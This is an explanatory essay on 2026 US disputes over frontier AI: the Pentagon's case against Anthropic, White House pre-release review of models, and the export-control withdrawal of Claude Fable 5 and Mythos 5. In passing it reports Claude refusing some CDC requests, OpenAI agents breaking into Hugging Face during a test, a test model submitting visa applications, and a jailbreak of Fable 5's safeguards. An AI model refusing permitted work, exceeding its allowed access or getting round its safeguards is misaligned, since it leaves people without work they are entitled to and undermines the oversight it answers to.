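Michael's main fear was that troops would come to depend on Claude and then lose it during an operation. He wrote in his memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also objected that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in military decisions. In a later declaration, he explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but to a commander with minutes to decide, it would look like asking a company for permission.

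The Pentagon also pointed to two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. And during a military operation, an Anthropic executive talking with a Pentagon software supplier questioned the use of Claude, which Michael considered clearly permitted. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop it.

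Anthropic answered the fear of a shutdown with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once Claude Gov is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot see what users type, change the model or turn it off. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before accepting it. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores requests for risk, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two red lines on Claude Gov.

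The government then shifted its argument from interference during an operation to the risks of new model versions. Michael warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his declaration of 24 March covered only the risks of model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into a model before delivery. Lin counted the change against the Pentagon, because a risk as serious as a shutdown during an operation, if real, would presumably have stayed central to its case. But the narrower argument is better, because a model can refuse a request without any action by Anthropic at the time. Testers cannot try every request that a battle might produce, so some refusals may be unexpected, and to the soldier using the model they would look much like a shutdown.

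The government conceded that every developer's model has this problem, but argued that Anthropic was harder to trust. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that has refused two uses on principle might well refuse a third. But Anthropic had just dropped most of its restrictions, and its two red lines dated from the start of its work for the Pentagon.

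In a November CNBC interview, which Freedom Bunker reproduced, Michael also argued that many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a tool they are not allowed to use for weapons is itself a supply chain risk. This is a good reason for a weapons company to choose another model, but it does little to justify the designation, because a product can be unsuitable for one job without any sabotage or manipulation.

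Officials' own conduct also complicates the case. Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC, that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage from the company, since they had just threatened to commandeer its services and other agencies were soon working with it on its newer Mythos model. Dependence on Claude could reasonably explain most of this. The Pentagon had no immediate replacement on its classified networks, and the more it needed Claude, the more a refusal would have hurt. Dependence helps explain the six-month phase-out and the Defense Production Act threat, but it does little to explain Michael's friendly email on 4 March.

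### The ruling in California

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on most of its claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under § 3252. The statute is aimed at hidden acts, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it lost the negotiation, but Judge Lin found no evidence for this. She observed that many defence software vendors could put something harmful in an update, and that negotiating hard does not make a vendor an adversary.

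She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, provided it instead. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI, but he did not claim that the regulation had changed. Hegseth told six congressional committees that no milder measure was reasonably available, but did not discuss any.

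The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume that he hadn't meant it literally. She declined because he had never withdrawn it.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its barely argued claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for the agencies that had done nothing, or taken only interim steps, in response to his order.

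The government appealed the March injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. In that order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges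 manage the military's AI supply during a war.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the 19 May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision. Axios quotes Katsas as saying that, even setting aside the angry posts and the fear of a remote off switch, the Pentagon would still have one concern: "The model is unpredictable."

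The Pentagon had meanwhile reconsidered the designation and confirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition in case the confirmation needed its own challenge (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court then joined the two cases.

On 25 September the panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind that FASCSA covers. Reuters reports that he took up Hegseth's warning that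 overly constrained models might shut down without notice and cause important operations to fail. In his view, it was for the President and the Secretary to decide how to balance that danger against others.

On this reasoning, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive if it announces in advance a restriction that might deny the military a function it needs. The majority's factual basis looks weaker than its legal argument. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Press accounts do not mention any refusals by Claude Gov, though the majority may have relied on some.

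Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within it, but that was the majority's position, so the summary almost certainly should say "did not". If so, she and Lin reached similar conclusions about two different statutes.

### Can both rulings be right?

The two rulings can be reconciled on the statutes, because § 3252 required Lin to find an adversary and FASCSA did not require the D.C. Circuit to find one. A defender of the majority can add that § 3252 already used the word "adversary" when Congress wrote "any person" into FASCSA in 2018, so the different wording should be read as a different requirement. The best reply is that Congress may have wanted to include saboteurs who work for no foreign power, such as a disgruntled engineer. That would explain the new wording without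 treating an open contract term as a threat.

The courts also reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that extended to companies' private business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much easier to connect to military operations.

They are harder to reconcile on retaliation. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its speech, even through a step they could lawfully take for another reason. Lin therefore asked whether Anthropic's public statements substantially motivated the government's action, and then whether the government would have done the same without them.

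Her best evidence came from the officials' own statements. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his post, Hegseth attacked the company for arrogance and ideology. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the dispute became public.

The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without trouble, and the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected its terms. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's public statement, which would be odd if his speech were the problem. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks, reasoning that if officials still wanted a deal, they could accept Anthropic's bargaining position and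 were punishing the publicity.

The D.C. Circuit majority sided with the government. Stanciuc reports that it found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon saw as essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation. This answers only part of Lin's point, which concerned Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand more than the company's views on regulation.

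Hegseth's offer to Anthropic on 24 February supports the majority more than Lin acknowledged. The company could avoid the designation by signing the clause, and Hegseth did not ask it to keep quiet. Lin thought that signing would not have helped, because the government later argued that Anthropic could tamper with its models whatever the contract said. But an argument a lawyer made in the summer is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

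Officials most likely had both motives. Anthropic's refusal alone could plausibly have led the Pentagon to remove Claude from military systems, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a contractor had to stop using it in unrelated work. Lin's finding of punishment is much more convincing for those measures. But she also found retaliation in the § 3252 designation, which had nearly the same practical effect as the FASCSA one and came from the same officials on the same day, so one of the two courts must be wrong about retaliation.

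The courts also disagree about notice. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to see the allegations and answer them before the Pentagon acted, unless there was a real emergency. She relied on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, the majority in Washington found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

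FASCSA's exception for urgency explains some of the difference, since it lets an agency act first and hear from the company afterwards. But the agency must still comply with the Constitution, so a lot depends on how urgent the matter was. The Pentagon's best evidence of urgency is the war with Iran, but Hegseth allowed six months for the phase-out, which suggests the matter was less urgent.

### The request for a rehearing

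On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also claimed that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's own precedents (probably including *Hesai*). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic repeated its retaliation claim and said the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors. As a result, it argued, any American company risks punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply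 Risk Ban*.

The government answered on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek reports. The claim has some merit, because FASCSA exclusions are rare and a ruling about one company's wartime contract may never affect anyone else. But the ruling could still reach other companies, because the panel decided what "any person" means in a statute that every agency head can use.

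Most outside groups that filed briefs before the September ruling supported Anthropic. The court's docket lists briefs from 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, civil-liberties groups, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing for themselves. The only brief supporting the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, put the case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic would dispute the word "veto", since it had no way to block anything on Claude Gov and had offered to leave.

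The full court had apparently not ruled by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are not many, and a newer one suggests the opposite. In early December Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported that the full court had declined to revisit a panel ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. But four judges said new disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date, so the court's refusal is only weak evidence about Anthropic's chances.

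### What the Pentagon could have done instead

The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out after the May hearing. Lin agreed, noting that the Pentagon was always free to choose its supplier and that Anthropic was willing to cooperate in its own removal.

The government's mildest option was to let the two-year agreement expire and keep Claude off GenAI.mil until then. This would have carried almost no legal risk, but it would have left a supplier that officials distrusted in place until mid-2027.

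Termination for convenience is faster, and the government does not have to allege fault. It pays the contractor for work already done and for the reasonable costs of closing out the contract, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. An other transaction agreement does not include this right automatically, though the parties usually write in something similar. A contractor can challenge a termination as bad faith but seldom wins.

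The Pentagon could also realistically have bought from another vendor. Hegseth told Amodei in February that it had many others, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. New suppliers would have needed time to get onto classified networks, but the designation did not avoid that delay.

The government mainly objected that none of this would stop a contractor from building Claude into a product and selling it to the military. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo. She pointed to debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a company from federal contracts for misconduct or poor performance. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and once it is debarred, contractors generally may not give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000.

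The Pentagon has the stronger position in this exchange. The rule on subcontracts exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. Refusing a contract term is also not normally grounds for debarment.

The Pentagon could have taken the narrower step of writing into its contracts that suppliers may not use Claude in specified military systems. It would have had to negotiate the change with existing contractors and perhaps pay some of them for the extra work. But the clause would have covered the products that worried Michael without the Pentagon calling Anthropic an adversary or restricting anyone's private business.

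Even these ordinary steps have a constitutional limit. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech. Courts give officials more leeway in managing contracts than in punishing companies more broadly, so the Pentagon could probably have defended a termination based on the two refused uses. Its case would have been stronger if Hegseth had given that reason without also accusing the company of arrogance.

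## Who decides when a model with dangerous capabilities may be released?

Legally, the developer decides, because the government has no authority to require a review before release, as Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* pointed out. The bills that would change this had not passed by early December 2026. In practice, the White House has had a large say since June, when it told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and reportedly began approving the model's first customers.

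### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, a month after it sued the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Its reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Whoever gets such a model first has an advantage, because it can help a bank patch a flaw or help a criminal break in through it. Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let about 50 selected organisations scan their own code with the model.

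Anthropic itself decided to limit the release of Mythos Preview. No law required it to, and it chose the partners and set the conditions for access. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* reported that the company did not plan to make the model generally available but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards. The article also reported that Anthropic had been discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials despite the litigation. It is unclear when these talks began or whether officials could test the model before the partners got it.

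By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is the company's own figure and doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, but it suggests that the head start was useful. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, after working for several weeks with the first partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

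Even if Anthropic's judgement was sound, a private head start has two weaknesses that give the government reason to take part. The head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model, and Anthropic cannot make its competitors wait. A company choosing its own partners may also overlook a small water utility that needs the model more than a large software firm does.

### The May draft

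The government could already test unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see all of a model's capabilities, including those the safeguards would normally block. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

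The White House was considering a more formal arrangement, an order that would give the government a role in vetting every new model, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the *New York Times*. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to the models but no power to block them. By 20 May, a draft order had several layers of review to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" and then assess them before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The draft reportedly allowed the government up to 90 days with a model.

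The White House pulled the draft on 21 May. Industry pressure is the best available explanation, but the evidence is thin. Tech Jack Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), a compliance briefing, mentions reports of lobbying calls by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks. The White House had not confirmed those reports. The order that Trump signed twelve days later fits that explanation, since it allows a third of the time the draft did and states that it does not require licensing.

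Ninety days is long by the industry's standards. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about ten weeks, so under the draft, a review of GPT-5.6 could still have been running when Astra was ready. But a month is a short time to find out what a new model can do, especially if the testers start without the developer's tools.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up this process:

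1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Director of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
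4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the release to the public, though news reports often don't make this clear. If the order had applied in April, the government could have had Mythos Preview before any of the 50 Glasswing partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage and does not define when the 30 days begin if a developer skips that stage and releases to everyone at once.

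Thirty days is also the maximum length of the review, and nothing has to happen when it ends. Section 3 sets no standard that a model must meet and gives no power to extend the review. If the NSA discovers on day 29 that a model can break into a power grid, it can tell the developer and help choose the partners, but it cannot use the order to stop the release.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The focus on cyber makes sense as a response to Mythos, but it leaves out a danger that developers themselves test for.

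Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but it does not ban licensing itself. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one that same month to restrict an Anthropic model through an export-control letter. Like NSPM-11, the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's finding cannot sue under it.

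### GPT-5.6: the government approves the customers

OpenAI's next release came before the framework was ready. According to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), several outlets reported on 25 June that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman wrote in a staff memo, reported by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

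This went beyond the process that Trump had ordered three weeks earlier:

| | Section 3 of the order | GPT-5.6 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Director of the NSA | Reportedly the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| By what standard | A threshold on a classified benchmark | Concern about cyber risk, with no known threshold |
| Early users | Developer and government select them together | The government approves each customer |
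| Length | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A preview of unstated length |
| If the developer declines | The review does not take place | Unknown |

Hashim called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. He regretted the lack of standards but thought it was good that the government was acting at all. OpenAI did not legally need a licence to release the model, but a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 that week still needed a federal official's approval.

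Altman went along with the arrangement with some reluctance, telling the government that it was "not our preferred long term model". Hashim, citing Axios, adds that the delay was partly to let officials finish their own system of tests. If so, OpenAI was waiting as much for the government to get ready as for a result about GPT-5.6.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

Officials finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), and the White House presented the final version to a group of companies on 4 August. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that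 they agreed to the arrangement, but there seems to be no public list of members.

The White House decided not to publish the text, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported. It also barred people at the meeting from scanning or photographing the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and it does not seem to have been published since.

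Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings. By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several offices take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so testers see nearly what the public will get, but the developer has little time left to change it.

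The framework, unlike the order, excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This exclusion is odd on security grounds, because a check before release matters most for these models. A developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already copied. The practical defence applies only to Chinese developers, who provide much of the competition in open models and would not submit to an American review anyway. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). American companies also release open models, and they might well have agreed to take part.

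A month later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start the process, who would review their models or how to tell whether a model was covered. One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also had no procedure for telling the public about accidents with unreleased models, although OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer.

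### GPT-6 Astra: restricted features

GPT-6 Astra was the first major OpenAI release after the August meeting. It was also the first model OpenAI placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework. It is unclear whether Astra went through the process, or whether the NSA found it to be a covered frontier model.

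OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, a useful model, from everyone outside Glasswing. OpenAI's approach lets ordinary customers use the model for everything else, but a hacker may find a way around the safeguards and gain much of what the testers have.

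Releases have continued at the same pace. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among November's new models, so any review they had did not prevent their release.

### What "voluntary" means here

A company can legally refuse a review, but the risks of refusing are harder to determine because the government requesting it is also a large customer and can restrict the company's products. When the White House told OpenAI to wait, OpenAI had an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks. It had also seen the Pentagon blacklist one of its main competitors and the Commerce Department restrict that competitor's newest model. OpenAI therefore had reason to consider its own contracts even without a threat from an official.

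A court would probably want evidence of a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech they dislike. Courts look at the official's tone and wording, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences for refusing. The White House had plenty of power over OpenAI, but nobody has published what it wrote or said. Courts also haven't settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. And a company that went along with a request to protect its relationship with the government is unlikely to risk that relationship by suing.

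Companies may also cooperate because they want to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before there was an order. Developers can benefit from working with the NSA, which knows things about foreign hackers that they don't. They also get some protection from blame if a model causes harm after officials have examined it. Fear of the government is not a good explanation for everything Anthropic did, since it refused the Pentagon's contract terms despite serious consequences, though its two ongoing lawsuits may have given it more reason than anyone to please officials.

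There seems to be no public example of a developer declining a review, which would be the best test of whether developers can refuse. The closest case is Anthropic's contract dispute, which any developer's lawyer would cite as a risk of refusing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the White House moved from reviewing models to reviewing how companies supervise themselves. Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Microsoft, which took part in the August framework, did not sign.

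The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text, which adds some detail about the four "layers of controls and audits". The internal controls must monitor for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The internal team must make sure that any problems get fixed. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the external auditor.

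The accord covers more dangers than the executive order, which deals only with cyber capabilities, but it sets no conditions for release. A company whose auditor finds a serious problem must fix it, but has no deadline and may sell the model in the meantime. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a breach.

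Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it is not legally binding. AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Still, a chief executive who signs a public text next to the President gives employees, journalists and investors specific commitments to hold the company to. An external auditor who reports to the board also makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance later. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the steps one day.

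### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* observed that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

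*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, so its report is due about 12 February 2027. The members also asked the President's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

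The Force has nevertheless acted rather like a regulator. That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The published accord doesn't include this deadline. It is unclear whether the deadline applies to developers that never signed the accord, or what happens to a company that misses it.

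The membership makes it harder to call any of this purely voluntary. Ferguson's agency could treat a broken promise under the accord as deception. Michael is building the system developers will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. He was also Anthropic's opponent in the contract dispute, and the company would now have to warn him early about its own failures. A company in that position would have reason to report the minimum, though Anthropic may be confident that he will keep the two jobs separate.

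Kupor wants more than self-reporting. He suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials keep the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, so they encourage developers to be careful but don't give officials much help in deciding whether a model should be released.

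### Should review stay voluntary?

The administration's main argument is that it can act faster than Congress. Officials finished a framework within four months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, while Congress passed nothing. A statute written in April would also have been designed for the models that existed then. Clayton thinks delay is itself dangerous, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports. Delay also hurts defenders, who cannot use a model to patch vulnerabilities until they have access to it.

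This is a good reason to act before Congress does, but a weaker reason to avoid a law altogether, since the voluntary process was also slow. OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 while officials worked out how to test it, and companies still lacked answers to basic questions in September. A licensing law could be slower, but it could also set a deadline after which the developer may release the model.

Technical cooperation is a stronger argument for the voluntary approach. Testers learn most from a model without its safeguards and from engineers who explain where it behaves strangely. Companies that see the government as an adviser may offer both freely, whereas a company facing a possible ban would have its lawyers check every answer. But other industries combine cooperation with compulsion. Clayton's own example is finance, where banks developed risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities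 and Exchange Commission, even though both regulators can fine banks or restrict their business.

A developer can ignore the whole process. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry, the day after the August meeting, that companies outside it might not opt in because they do not know what the framework involves. This may hardly matter while the most capable American models come from a few companies that have all agreed to take part. That may be the case this year, but it will become less so as the smaller developers the White House left out catch up.

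Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy in the White House's review of frontier models may be unavoidable, because a published hacking benchmark could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train its model to score just below it. Neither risk explains why the White House keeps the rest of the framework private. It could publish who conducts the review, how a company applies and how long officials have to answer without revealing any test questions. Without that information, customers and smaller developers cannot tell whether officials treat similar models the same way.

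Companies have no appeal because the government has promised not to license models. If it cannot block a release, it has made no decision for a court to reverse. That would be fine if officials only gave advice, but in June they approved OpenAI's customers one at a time. A licensing statute would normally require officials to apply known criteria, decide by a certain date and give reasons that a judge could review, but OpenAI had none of these protections. It could wait a few weeks for GPT-5.6, but a small company with one product and a few months of cash might not survive the same delay.

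## Can a government withdraw a released model when no law provides for it?

The US government forced the withdrawal of two released models in June 2026, and it lasted 18 days. No statute lets officials recall an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. It sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter restricted only foreigners' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. It is doubtful that export law allows this, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

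### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who claimed that the officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

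A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

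The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could still legally use both models, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that night.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June. After more talks, Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps:

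| | 12 June letter | 26 June letter | 30 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Licence needed for any foreign person | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No licence needed |
| Fable 5 | Licence needed for any foreign person | No change | No licence needed |
| In practice | Both models off for everyone | Anthropic begins restoring Mythos 5 to approved US organisations | Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July; Mythos 5 stays limited to selected partners |

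The model with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials could vet a short list of users more easily than they could judge a safeguard on a model open to the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the list was in an annex and that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so officials still influenced who got the model.

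### Two accounts of one jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Both sides accept that Amazon found one, but they disagree about how much it let the model do and how Anthropic reacted.

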